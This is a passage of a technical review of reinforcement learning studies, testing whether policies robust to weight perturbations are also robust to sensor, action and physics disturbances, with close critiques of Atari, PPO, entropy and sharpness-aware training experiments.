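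Conversely, a policy can withstand weight noise but fail under sensor noise. Suppose the only sensor reads either 0.001 or −0.001, and the task gives a reward of 100 if the action is within 0.1 of 1 for the positive reading or within 0.1 of −1 for the negative one. A policy with w = 1,000 and b = 0 solves it. Weight noise of 0.02 changes w·x by about 0.00002, and the same noise in the bias changes the action by about 0.02, so almost every perturbed copy succeeds. But sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 typically moves the action by about 0.5, and the policy succeeds only 16% of the time. The sensor still provides enough information to do better, since a policy that output 1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one would succeed about 98% of the time under the same noise.

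This second policy depends on tiny observations and huge weights. Normalising the observations to a standard scale, as Lee and Yoon did, makes such a mismatch much less likely. It would not help the robot that wavers in front of the post, because noise that changes at every step causes that failure, not the scale of the sensors.

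## Weight noise and observation noise measured on the same agents

Neither kind of robustness guarantees the other, but the two could still occur together in the policies that training produces. Researchers can test this by perturbing both the weights and the observations of a set of trained policies and checking whether the policies that withstand one also withstand the other. Few have done this, and most of those were studying a different question.

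### Seven algorithms on Atari

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games so that others can compare what the algorithms learn. A2C and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X are value-based, meaning the network estimates how much reward each action will bring and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two are evolution strategies (ES) and a genetic algorithm. All seven used the same three convolutional layers, which received the last four frames of the game as small grey images.

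The noise tests covered 13 games, with three independent runs per algorithm and game. In one test, Such and colleagues added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the images. In the other, they added it to the convolutional weights but not to the later layers, because those differ between algorithms. They set random play at zero and plotted the average score once relative to the algorithm's own score without noise and once relative to the best score of any algorithm on that game.

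Under image noise, the four algorithms that represent a policy directly (A2C, IMPALA, ES and the genetic algorithm) declined less steeply relative to their own scores than the value-based ones did. A2C and IMPALA were the most robust to weight noise. Such and colleagues had expected the evolutionary methods to be the most robust because those methods train by perturbing parameters, but the researchers describe the trend as tentative.

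The two tests therefore give consistent results for A2C and IMPALA but not for ES and the genetic algorithm, which performed fairly well on noisy images but did not stand out under weight noise. Something other than parameter robustness may have helped them, possibly how they use the four frames. The gradient-based networks gave the newest frame the largest weights, whereas the evolutionary networks weighted no frame more heavily than the others. If the noise is independent in each frame, averaging four nearly identical frames halves it relative to the signal.

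Another possible explanation is simpler play, since noise on the screen has little effect on an agent that ignores most of it. On Seaquest, A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm all settled on mediocre behaviour, similar enough that an image classifier often confused the three when identifying which algorithm had produced a frame.

This is part of a larger problem, which is that the algorithms started from unequal scores. Suppose random play earns 100 points, a crude agent 200 and a good one 2,000, and that noise reduces the agents' scores to 180 and 1,200. The crude agent has kept 80% of its lead over random play and the good one only 58%, but the good one still scores more than six times as much. The value-based methods had better absolute scores overall, which Such and colleagues acknowledge confounds their result on image noise. They planned a follow-up with agents matched at human-level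 scores.

The comparison with each algorithm's own score also covers only ten of the 13 games in both tests. It leaves out the other three because at least one algorithm played worse than random in each before any noise was added. The exclusion is sensible, since a percentage of a negative lead over random play would be meaningless.

The weight noise raises the same worry as in the Humanoid experiment, since Such and colleagues do not report scaling it to the size of the weights. Scaling could matter a lot because Nisioti and colleagues found that, on small control tasks, the genetic algorithm's weights grew by one to two orders of magnitude during training, while those of ES and the policy-gradient methods stayed near their initial scale.

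Even without these problems, a ranking of algorithms would not answer the question, because an algorithm's average can hide what happens among its policies. Here are six invented policies, with the share of return that each keeps under each kind of noise:

| Policy | Weight noise | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, run 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Algorithm A, run 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Algorithm A, run 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
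| Algorithm B, run 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Algorithm B, run 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Algorithm B, run 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Among the three runs of each algorithm, the policy that copes best with weight noise copes worst with observation noise, so using weight noise to choose a run would pick the wrong one every time. The two kinds of robustness seem to go together only when the algorithms are compared by their averages, which are 0.7 in both tests for algorithm A and 0.3 in both for algorithm B. The Atari tests involved 21 agents on each game, enough to look for a correlation across policies, but Such and colleagues report only averages by algorithm.

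### Sensor offsets in a changing task

Nisioti and colleagues have since made a closer comparison, with weight noise scaled to each layer. They trained ES, a genetic algorithm, PPO and several PPO variants on sequences of twenty tasks without telling the agents when the task changed. In some sequences the change added a fixed random offset to the observations, and in others it altered the physics or reversed the actions. At each switch, they recorded the agent's return on the next task before any further training, a measure they call zero-shot transfer.

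In theory, robustness to weight noise and to observation noise should be most closely linked when the observation noise is a fixed offset, because an offset that lasts a whole episode is exactly equivalent to a shift of the first-layer biases. The results fit this prediction when algorithms are compared. ES generally tolerated larger weight noise than PPO before failing its task. It also had the highest zero-shot transfer in ten of fourteen settings, and significantly beat every gradient-based method in eight.

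However, "zero-shot" is misleading here. When two tasks alternate over a sequence of twenty, 18 of the 19 switches return the agent to a task it has already trained on. In the sequences with ten offsets, each visited twice, 10 of the 19 switches return it to an earlier task. Much of the measured transfer is therefore performance retained from earlier training, and an algorithm that changes its weights less between tasks will retain more whether or not its solutions are flat.

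The offsets were also too large for local flatness to explain much. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an episode ends once the pole leans by about 0.2 radians, but the offset on each sensor had a standard deviation of 1 in the ten-offset sequences.

The width of the neighbourhood predicted the size of the benefit poorly. On CartPole with two alternating offsets, ES's neighbourhood was 43 times as wide as PPO's, while that of PBT-PPO, which trains a population of PPO agents, was 4.5 times as wide as PPO's. On a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best learner, ES kept 0.60 of its performance on a task after training on the other, and PBT-PPO kept 0.49. On Acrobot with reversed actions, the genetic algorithm's neighbourhood was 1.8 times as wide as PPO's, but its return fell to that of an untrained policy at each switch.

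Nisioti and colleagues did find that a related measure, the shared neighbourhood, correlated strongly with how much an agent learned minus how much it forgot, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across methods and settings. The shared neighbourhood is the fraction of perturbed copies that solve both the current task and the next one, with noise a tenth as large as each layer's weights. The correlation also held when they compared methods only within the same setting.

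But the shared neighbourhood counts a perturbed copy only if it solves the next task, and a policy that fails that task will seldom have many nearby copies that solve it. The measure therefore combines tolerance of weight noise with performance on the changed task, so its correlation with remembering both tasks cannot show that tolerance of weight noise produces that performance.

PBT-PPO had the widest neighbourhood of the gradient-based methods and the best balance of learning and forgetting among them in eight of eighteen settings. Flatness does not seem to explain this advantage, because PBT-PPO's neighbourhood narrowed over training while its lead in retained return grew. Nisioti and colleagues traced the advantage to less frequent updating, since each member of the population makes only an eighth of the usual number of updates. A single PPO agent with the same reduced number of updates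 did about as well on Acrobot and MountainCar with changing offsets.

### Entropy, flatness and noisy sensors

*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) varied one setting within PPO instead of comparing algorithms. The setting was the entropy coefficient, which controls the size of the bonus an agent receives for acting unpredictably. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) had found that more random policies smooth the optimization landscape. If this smoothing leaves the final policy in a flatter region, and flat regions protect against domain noise, then a larger bonus should produce policies that cope better with noisy sensors.

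They trained controllers for two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Chaos is a demanding test because small errors grow quickly. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five bonus levels, including zero. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies optimized the same objective for the remaining three quarters. They trained the policies without observation noise, then tested them with fresh Gaussian noise added to the sensor readings at three intensities.

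The controllers minimise a cost J, and the measure of damage is

(J with noise − J without noise) / J without noise.

A policy whose cost rises from 100 to 130 scores 0.3, and lower scores are better. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues compared this score with two kinds of measurement that need no noise. The first is the product of the norms of the network's layers, which gives an upper limit on how fast the action can change with the observation. The second is the trace of the Fisher information, which they use as an indicator of flatness.

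On the Lorenz system, policies trained with a larger bonus generally lost less performance under noise, and their layer norms and Fisher values were lower too. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, robustness improved up to an intermediate bonus and then got worse at the largest one. The layer norms fell and then rose over the same range. The Fisher values were concentrated at intermediate bonuses, but had long tails of very high values both without a bonus and with the largest one.

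That reversal is the most persuasive part of the study because the two measurements kept predicting robustness when the bonus no longer did. If robustness and both measurements had each moved in one direction as the bonus increased, any side effect of the bonus could have explained the pattern. Still, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues read the relationship off plots of the five groups and give no correlation coefficient across the 50 policies for each system. We therefore don't know how well the measurements would rank two policies trained with the same bonus.

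It is also unclear how much the Fisher information says about flat regions of the return. These policies draw each action from a Gaussian whose mean μ comes from the network and whose spread σ is a separate learned parameter. For a single action component, the trace in a given state works out as

‖∇θ μ‖² / σ²,

the squared gradient of the mean action with respect to the weights, divided by the variance. No reward appears in it. It measures whether the action changes with the weights, which is only one of the two ways in which a return can be flat.

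A larger σ could also explain a lower trace, because doubling σ cuts the trace to a quarter even if the network is exactly the same. An early bonus for randomness might leave a policy with a larger σ at the end of training, which would lower its trace without any change in how the network responds to its weights or its sensors. Reporting the gradient and σ separately would show whether this happened.

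If the gradient did fall, the result would be good evidence for the first-layer link. Ma and Ying's inequality implies that a smaller weight gradient should usually come with more tolerance for sensor noise. But this link is between weights and actions, and does not require the return to be flat.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured how much each training update changed the policy's action probabilities, but they did not add noise to the weights. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the largest changes came with no bonus and with the largest bonus, the same two levels where the Fisher values had long tails. This is roughly what we would expect if those policies were more sensitive to their weights. However, larger weight updates would produce the same pattern, and the comparison covers training as a whole rather than the finished policy.

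### Deleting weights and attacking observations

ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed weights and observations at the same time. They borrowed the method from *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023), which had applied it to image classifiers. It deletes weights according to their size by setting them to zero. A high-pass filter deletes every weight below a threshold, a low-pass filter deletes every weight above it, and a pulse-wave filter deletes only those in a narrow band. A set of weights is "fragile" if deleting it lowers the return, "robust" if deleting it changes nothing, and "antifragile" if deleting it raises the return.

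They trained PPO policies on three simulated robots and attacked the observations by shifting every sensor reading by ε in whichever direction made the policy less confident in its chosen action. The return of Hopper, a one-legged robot, dropped to almost zero at ε = 0.5. Walker2D's return dropped from about 2,000 to 500 once ε reached 1, while HalfCheetah's dropped from 2,500 to about 1,500 at ε = 2.

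They then applied the filters with and without the attack. Deleting the small weights lowered the return in both conditions. Deleting the largest weights raised it at some thresholds on Hopper and Walker2D, with a slightly smaller gain under attack. Band deletion had inconsistent effects. On HalfCheetah, it raised the return for some bands without the attack but lowered it at most thresholds under attack.

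The importance of a group of weights was therefore often similar with clean and with corrupted observations. This does not show whether a policy that tolerates weight changes also tolerates sensor errors. Testing that would require comparing many policies for the same robot, but ul Abdeen and Jin compare groups of weights inside each policy. Their scores also subtract the unfiltered policy's return under the same attack, which removes the differences in observation robustness that such a comparison would need.

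The deletions are also very different from small random noise. Most of the weights are close to zero, so a high-pass filter with even a low threshold removes most of the network. The resulting collapse in return is therefore weak evidence about the small weights in particular.

Deleting the largest weights helped slightly less when the observations were corrupted. It should have helped more if the main reason it works is that large weights amplify sensor errors, as the layer norms in the entropy study suggest they can. The single-step attack may also understate the worst case, since two iterative attacks, which normally find more damaging errors, did less harm here. This is partly due to repeated clipping and resampling, according to ul Abdeen and Jin.

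### Cliffs and noisy neighbourhoods

Other studies examine how return varies with small changes to a trained policy's parameters. They perturb only the parameters, but they explain what goes wrong when a slightly altered policy fails, which helps in judging whether a sensor error would cause the same failure.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped the return around PPO policies in 27 environments by perturbing the weights in random directions, with perturbations scaled to the weights. Easier tasks tended to have broad hills or plateaus, while Atari games with rare rewards had flat regions or jagged spikes. Maps from 18 separate training runs on the same task looked very similar. So part of a policy's apparent robustness comes from the task, and pooling policies from different tasks could make two kinds of robustness correlate even when neither affects the other.

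Sullivan and colleagues often found cliffs along the policy gradient, the direction that should improve the policy. At a cliff, the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. To test whether cliffs affect training, they trained 12 checkpoints facing a cliff and 12 others for a few more steps with A2C or PPO. With one typical choice of settings, A2C lost 7.0% of its return at the cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere, while PPO lost 0.2% at the cliffs and 0.1% elsewhere. PPO's return never changed by more than 0.4% under any of the eight choices of settings, so PPO may have escaped the cliffs simply because it barely changed the policy.

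A test with random weight noise can miss a nearby cliff along the gradient, because a random direction in a large network is almost perpendicular to the gradient. But the difference between training steps and random steps depends on which training steps one tests. Nisioti and colleagues moved PPO policies along the total change that training made over the next task, and compared this with random changes of the same size. The policies typically lost the ability to do the task they had already learned at the same distance in both cases.

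Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how a single training update affects a policy in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They took 600 policies from various stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative next updates from different batches of data and ran the resulting policies. The physics and the policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so any difference in return came from the parameters.

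A policy is in a noisy neighbourhood if different updates to it lead to widely different returns. Rahn and colleagues measured this partly by the left-tail probability, the chance that an update leaves the policy with less than half the most common return. This probability was above zero for many policies and reached roughly 10%. It could differ greatly between policies with the same average return, so average return alone is not enough to tell whether a policy's neighbourhood is noisy.

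Rahn and colleagues compared the rewards of successful and failing copies of the same policy at each step and found that the failures were sudden. The two copies usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. Walker2D then fell over, which ended the episode, while HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward and only sometimes recovered. On Hopper, a policy in a noisy neighbourhood had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster than the upright, very stable gait of a policy in a smooth neighbourhood.

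This is the best reason in these studies to expect a link with domain noise. If a gait is so close to falling that a tiny change in the network's actions can topple it, a similar change caused by a sensor error might topple it too, because the source of the disturbance would matter less than the weakness of the gait. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies in smooth neighbourhoods could "possibly" cope with other unexpected disturbances after deployment, but they disturb only the parameters in their main experiments.

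*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) describes a similar sensitivity in behaviour cloning, where a network learns to imitate an expert's actions. Small parameter changes made the reward swing between good and bad, although the training loss was smooth and nearly linear over the same region. The loss scores each action separately, but the return also depends on the states that earlier actions led to, so small errors can build up. A flat training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a flat return, and measuring flatness on single actions, as in the entropy study, could also miss this kind of failure.

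### Leaving a noisy neighbourhood

Rahn and colleagues also found that policies can move to smoother neighbourhoods without losing much return. When they interpolated between the parameters of two policies from the same training run, the return almost never collapsed, even if the policies differed greatly in stability. It collapsed much more often between policies from different runs. Pairs from the same run would suit a test with sensor noise very well, because they share an algorithm and a task and can have the same return, which removes the main confounds of the Atari comparison.

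To find smoother neighbourhoods deliberately, they added a check to TD3. Before accepting an update, the procedure samples further updates from the new parameters and averages the worst of the resulting returns. It rejects the update if that average is too far below the current policy's. After 40 gradient steps, the left-tail probability had fallen more than it did with ordinary TD3. The policies had become more stable under further training, which is what the check selects for.

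*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) tried a method that takes less compute. It trained PPO with a critic that predicts a distribution of future returns from each state, reflecting randomness in the task, and penalised distributions with heavy tails (high kurtosis) or a lopsided shape (high skewness). It then measured how much the return varied after different parameter updates. The experiment therefore bears on whether discouraging variability from the task also reduces variability from parameter updates.

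The table gives the standard deviation of the return after an update, averaged over ten training runs. Lower means a smoother neighbourhood.

| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Heavy-tail penalty | Lopsidedness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 | 227 |

The heavy-tail penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D and by 27% on Ant, with similar returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Predicting the distribution without penalising its shape raised the spread on Walker2D to 1,246, so prediction alone did not explain the gains. Jabs and colleagues also retested Rahn and colleagues' rejection method, which likewise helped on three tasks and made HalfCheetah worse.

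Jabs and colleagues attribute the exception to the critic. On HalfCheetah, the variability of the critic's predictions already tracked the variability of the returns fairly well under ordinary PPO, with a correlation of 0.74, so the penalty had little to correct. The other correlations fit this explanation only loosely, since Ant and Hopper had almost the same correlation (0.49 and 0.50) but the penalty helped Hopper far more.

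On three of the four tasks, discouraging extreme outcomes caused by the task's own randomness also made policies less sensitive to parameter changes. This indirectly supports a connection, but in the reverse direction from the 2018 question, and the critic's predictions don't show how the policies perform with noisy sensors. A policy that avoids risky states could become less sensitive to both task randomness and parameter changes without either kind of robustness causing the other.

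## Training for flat reward, then changing the actions and the physics

Any flatness in the policies compared so far was incidental to their training. A better test is to train policies with and without an objective for flatness, keep everything else the same, and then disturb the task. Lee and Yoon did this by adding SAM to PPO.

The paper introduces the idea with a small navigation task, in which an agent has to reach a goal beyond two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. The PPO agent took the shortest path and passed dangerously close to the obstacles, while the agent trained with SAM avoided the gap and kept a safer distance. In a narrow gap, a small change in the parameters or a small error in an action can cause a collision. Training that penalises sensitivity to parameter changes should therefore also reduce sensitivity to action errors.

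### How SAM changes a PPO update

PPO alternates between collecting experience and learning from it. For each recorded action it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then maximises the average of

min( rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A ),

where r is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Then r is 1.3, but the clipped term counts it as 1.2, so the objective is 2.4 instead of 2.6. Raising the probability further gains nothing, which keeps each round of learning from changing the policy too much.

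With SAM, each round still starts by running the current policy and estimating the advantages. PPO's loss is the negative of the objective above. SAM computes the gradient g of this loss, temporarily moves the parameters by ρg/‖g‖, and computes a second gradient there on the same recorded data. It then uses the second gradient to update the original parameters.

Lee and Yoon's printed algorithm leaves out the minus sign, so anyone following it literally would train the policy to do worse. Their equations elsewhere define the loss correctly.

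They describe the goal as maximising the worst return of any policy within the radius ρ, but the algorithm never runs a perturbed policy in the task. It scores the perturbed parameters on data that the unperturbed policy collected. If a perturbed walker would reach states missing from those data, the loss cannot reflect what would happen there. ES, by contrast, runs every perturbed copy in the task. SAM flattens PPO's loss, so whether it also flattens the return has to be checked separately.

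Computing the second gradient lengthened each iteration from 0.13 to 0.23 seconds on Hopper and from 1.22 to 1.5 seconds on HalfCheetah. To reach a return of 3,000 on Hopper, SAM+PPO needed 8% more time than PPO but 15% fewer simulator steps.

### Three simulated robots

The main experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Lee and Yoon trained each algorithm with five random seeds and averaged 100 evaluation runs for each test. PPO and SAM+PPO used the same network, with three hidden layers of 64 tanh units, and the same settings apart from SAM's radius. Neither was trained with disturbances in the task.

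The other two algorithms train for robustness directly. Robust Natural Actor-Critic (RNAC) optimises for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics, and Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains the agent alongside an adversary that disturbs it. RARL had a wider network and larger batches, so the comparison between RARL and SAM+PPO is less controlled than the one between PPO and SAM+PPO.

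After training, Lee and Yoon added fresh Gaussian noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. In separate tests, they scaled torso mass by factors of 0.5 to 1.5 and floor friction by factors of 0.4 to 1.6. The table shows results for one level of each disturbance. Each cell has the return without the disturbance, the return with it, and the retention ratio, which is the second divided by the first.

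| Disturbance | Task | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, 0.2 | HalfCheetah | 4758 → 1469 (31%) | 5484 → 2014 (37%) | 4996 → 3412 (68%) | 6523 → 4949 (76%) |
| | Hopper | 3217 → 1467 (46%) | 3445 → 1321 (38%) | 2819 → 1645 (58%) | 3766 → 2312 (61%) |
| | Walker2d | 4883 → 607 (12%) | 4147 → 652 (16%) | 4020 → 764 (19%) | 5129 → 2033 (40%) |
| Torso mass × 1.2 | HalfCheetah | 4837 → 3865 (80%) | 5485 → 4844 (88%) | 6561 → 6016 (92%) | 6562 → 6210 (95%) |
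| | Hopper | 3215 → 1556 (48%) | 3303 → 1759 (53%) | 3136 → 3078 (98%) | 3499 → 3508 (100%) |
| | Walker2d | 4957 → 782 (16%) | 4373 → 741 (17%) | 4393 → 4343 (99%) | 5205 → 5284 (102%) |
| Friction × 0.88 | HalfCheetah | 4723 → 4774 (101%) | 5446 → 5422 (100%) | 6560 → 6516 (99%) | 6562 → 6539 (100%) |
| | Hopper | 3075 → 1580 (51%) | 3653 → 679 (19%) | 3136 → 2161 (69%) | 3500 → 2728 (78%) |
| | Walker2d | 4996 → 4756 (95%) | 4438 → 3844 (87%) | 4426 → 2828 (64%) | 5073 → 5134 (101%) |

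SAM+PPO had the highest disturbed return in all nine rows and the highest retention ratio in eight. The exception was HalfCheetah on a slightly more slippery floor, which hardly affected any of the algorithms.

Larger changes to the physics separated the algorithms further. With Hopper's torso 30% heavier, SAM+PPO still kept 98% of its return. RARL had also kept 98% when the torso was 20% heavier, but it fell to 43% at 30%. Friction hurt SAM+PPO more. When it rose by 24%, SAM+PPO kept only 44% of its return on Hopper, compared with 18% for PPO and 29% for RARL. When Lee and Yoon changed mass and friction together, SAM+PPO did especially well on slippery floors and slightly worse where friction was extremely high.

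They also tested reward noise, but only during training. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, then evaluated the policies without them. SAM+PPO scored 92% of its noise-free result on HalfCheetah, 96% on Hopper and 83% on Walker2d, while PPO scored 77%, 93% and 46%. Errors that average zero do not change which policy is best, so this test measures how well an algorithm learns from noisier data, not what a finished policy can tolerate.

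RARL's undisturbed return on HalfCheetah is 4,996 in the action-noise test, 6,561 in the mass test and 5,620 in the reward-noise test, although the undisturbed task is the same in all three. Lee and Yoon don't explain the difference, and their tables give no spread across the five training runs. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but the gap between 16% and 102% on Walker2d is much harder to attribute to chance.

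### How much flatter were the policies?

Lee and Yoon used two measurements to check that SAM had made the reward flatter: the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and an average over Gaussian noise in the parameters, which is closer to what ES optimizes. Both were lower for SAM+PPO on every task. The average fell by a factor of 40 on HalfCheetah, 96 on Walker2d and only 1.9 on Hopper.

If flatness is what protects these policies, the tasks where SAM flattened the most should show the largest gains in robustness. This table sets the largest eigenvalues beside the gain in retention ratio over PPO, in percentage points computed before rounding:

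| Task | Largest eigenvalue, PPO | Largest eigenvalue, SAM+PPO | Gain, action noise | Gain, mass | Gain, friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 45 | 15 | −1 |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 27 | 86 | 6 |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 16 | 52 | 27 |

Across the three tasks, gains under action noise are larger where curvature fell more. Gains under friction changes run in exactly the opposite order, and gains under mass changes follow neither order. In Hopper, curvature fell by less than 40%, yet retention under a heavier torso doubled. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, and PPO left more room for improvement on some than on others. Still, the pattern is roughly what the theory suggests, because the argument that flatness helps with action errors has fewer gaps than the argument that it helps with changes in physics.

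The curvature figures may also partly reflect the spread σ of each policy's random actions, which complicated the Fisher values in the entropy study. This spread usually shrinks during PPO training. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, a study of why PPO agents gradually lose the ability to learn new things, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prove under fairly mild assumptions that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of PPO's loss grows in proportion to 1/σ² as σ approaches zero. If Lee and Yoon measured the Hessian of this loss, a policy with half the spread would look about four times as sharp even if its average action in every state were the same. The flatter policy would need a spread about 7.4 times as large to account for the 55-fold difference on HalfCheetah, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could be a substantial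 part of it.

The spread, σ, also matters for robustness. PPO explores by drawing random actions around the mean, so every PPO policy trains under a kind of action noise, and a larger σ means more of it. SAM penalises sharpness, and a larger σ reduces sharpness, so SAM might well keep σ larger. Its policies would then tolerate action noise because they had trained with more of it. Lee and Yoon do not report σ for either algorithm, though reporting it would be an easy way to test this explanation.

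Another possibility is that some policies push the motors to their limits. Lee and Yoon clip each noisy action to the range that the task allows. If the limit is 1 and a policy outputs 3, neither noise of 0.2 nor a small change in the weights alters the clipped action. Clipping makes such a policy both flat and robust to the test's action noise, but it would not help the policy on a slippery floor.

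Varying SAM's radius is the closest the study comes to varying flatness by degrees. On Hopper, radii of 0.001 and 0.005 gave little more robustness to action noise than plain PPO. A radius of 0.01 worked best, while 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable and lowered the return considerably. (Another passage in the same appendix contradicts this by naming 0.05 as the best value.) The useful range is evidently narrow. Lee and Yoon give flatness measurements for only one radius per task, so we can't tell whether robustness increased with flatness or only with the radius. And if they chose Hopper's radius of 0.01 because of this test, they tuned SAM+PPO on the same disturbance they later used to compare it with PPO, which gave it an advantage.

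### Flatness or skill?

These results are hard to interpret mainly because SAM+PPO also did better on the undisturbed tasks. In the action-noise test, before any noise was added, it scored 37% higher than PPO on HalfCheetah, 17% higher on Hopper and 5% higher on Walker2d. SAM may train better policies, and better policies may be more stable regardless of the shape of the return around them. For example, a well-trained runner might be further from losing its balance than a half-trained one.

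Dividing by the undisturbed return removes the head start, but a more skilful policy could still lose a smaller share of its return. It would be better to compare policies of equal skill, as Lehman and colleagues did. Lee and Yoon could do the same with earlier SAM+PPO checkpoints whose returns matched PPO's final return.

The existing results allow a rough version of this comparison. On HalfCheetah, skill remains a plausible explanation for the mass result. RARL and SAM+PPO had nearly the same undisturbed return, 6,561 and 6,562, and kept 92% and 95% of it with a heavier torso. PPO started at 4,837 and kept 80%. RARL's adversarial training may also have helped, so this does not prove that skill was responsible.

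On the other two robots, skill explains much less, and a high undisturbed return was neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness in these tests. In the mass test on Walker2d, PPO and SAM+PPO had undisturbed returns within 5% of each other, but PPO lost 84% of its return and SAM+PPO lost none. RARL had a lower undisturbed return than PPO but kept 99% of it. In the friction test on Hopper, RNAC started slightly above SAM+PPO but kept only 19% of its return, while SAM+PPO kept 78%.

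Lee and Yoon also ran two small tasks with discrete actions in which PPO and SAM+PPO had identical undisturbed scores. With noise, PPO fell from 500 to 464 on CartPole and from 200 to 175 on LunarLander, while SAM+PPO fell from 500 to 481 and from 200 to 188. SAM roughly halved the drop in both tasks. However, 500 is the highest possible score on CartPole, so one agent could be more skilled than the other even though their undisturbed scores match. Lee and Yoon also added the noise to the network's output scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to adding fresh noise to the last layer's biases, so the experiment tests robustness to changing parameter noise as much as to noise in the task.

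Without any training for flatness, RARL lost 1,584 points to action noise on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,574 for SAM+PPO, and its retention was within a few percentage points of SAM+PPO's in all three mass tests. Lee and Yoon measured flatness only for PPO and SAM+PPO, so it is unknown whether RARL's policies are also flat. If they are, that would be good evidence that flatness and robustness go together however a policy acquires them. If they are sharp, flatness would be only one of several ways to get similar robustness.

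Outside reinforcement learning, *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports that flatness alone was not always enough for generalization in experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. SAM found the flattest solutions, but on interpretable tasks such as modular arithmetic, they generalized only when another factor, such as weight decay, was also present. SAM combined with weight decay made the transition to generalization much faster. A flat policy's robustness may similarly depend partly on other aspects of its training.

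Even so, the comparison between PPO and SAM+PPO is a controlled experiment, unlike most of the evidence on this question. The two algorithms differed only in SAM, so it is reasonable to conclude that SAM caused the improvement. Concluding that it did so through flatness takes a further inference, because the action spread, saturated motors and skill could also explain the improvement.

Lee and Yoon did not test observation noise or new opponents. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to training language models for reasoning, credits them with showing robustness to "action, state, and reward uncertainties". They changed how the state evolves, but never added errors to what the policy observes. RARL's adversary was used only to train RARL's own policy, and no policy faced an unfamiliar opponent in the tests.

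### The figures for TRPO

Lee and Yoon also added SAM to TRPO to test whether the benefit depends on PPO. The appendix reports a similar advantage, but most of the TRPO figures repeat those for PPO. In the mass and friction tests, all twelve returns for plain TRPO are identical to those for plain PPO. The SAM+TRPO returns match the SAM+PPO returns on Walker2d, and also on Hopper except for one that differs by 2. On HalfCheetah, each is exactly 1,000 lower. In the mass test, for example, the returns are 6,562 and 6,210 for SAM+PPO and 5,562 and 5,210 for SAM+TRPO.

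Two different algorithms would not produce the same four-digit averages over several training runs this often. Someone most likely copied the values while preparing the table. The mass and friction rows therefore cannot count as a second test, and there is some doubt about which algorithm the shared numbers belong to.

The action-noise rows do differ. TRPO kept 31% on HalfCheetah, 47% on Hopper and 12% on Walker2d, while SAM+TRPO kept 72%, 65% and 40%. If these figures are sound, they support the action-noise finding for a second algorithm. For changes in mass and friction, Lee and Yoon's evidence comes only from PPO. Their code is public, so another group could rerun both sets of experiments.

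### Exact gradients and sharper policies

A year earlier, in *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea on a different kind of algorithm, Short Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC). SHAC uses a simulator whose physics it can differentiate, so it learns faster by computing how the return changes with each action instead of estimating it from trial and error. Bochem and colleagues suspected that this approach also leads to sharp solutions, because contact with the ground makes the return change abruptly.

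Their first comparison was consistent with this. On Ant, a four-legged robot, SHAC earned higher peak returns than PPO, but its return dropped faster when they changed the stiffness and damping of ground contact. They suggest that the noise in PPO's gradient estimates pushes it towards flatter regions, much as deliberate weight noise does in ES.

They then added adaptive SAM (ASAM), which scales each parameter's perturbation to the parameter's size. If two weights of 1 and 0.1 have equal gradients, ASAM moves the larger one a hundred times as far. This largely avoids the problem that a network can look sharp or flat depending on how its weights are scaled.

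They tested three policies per algorithm on Ant and Humanoid, with 100 episodes each. To disturb an action a, they mixed it with uniform random noise n between −1 and 1:

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λn.

At λ = 0.15, a full-strength action of 1 becomes 0.85 plus or minus noise of at most 0.15, so the motors are also weaker. The weakening alone is equivalent to a fixed change in the output layer's parameters, so this test is closer to parameter perturbation than Lee and Yoon's.

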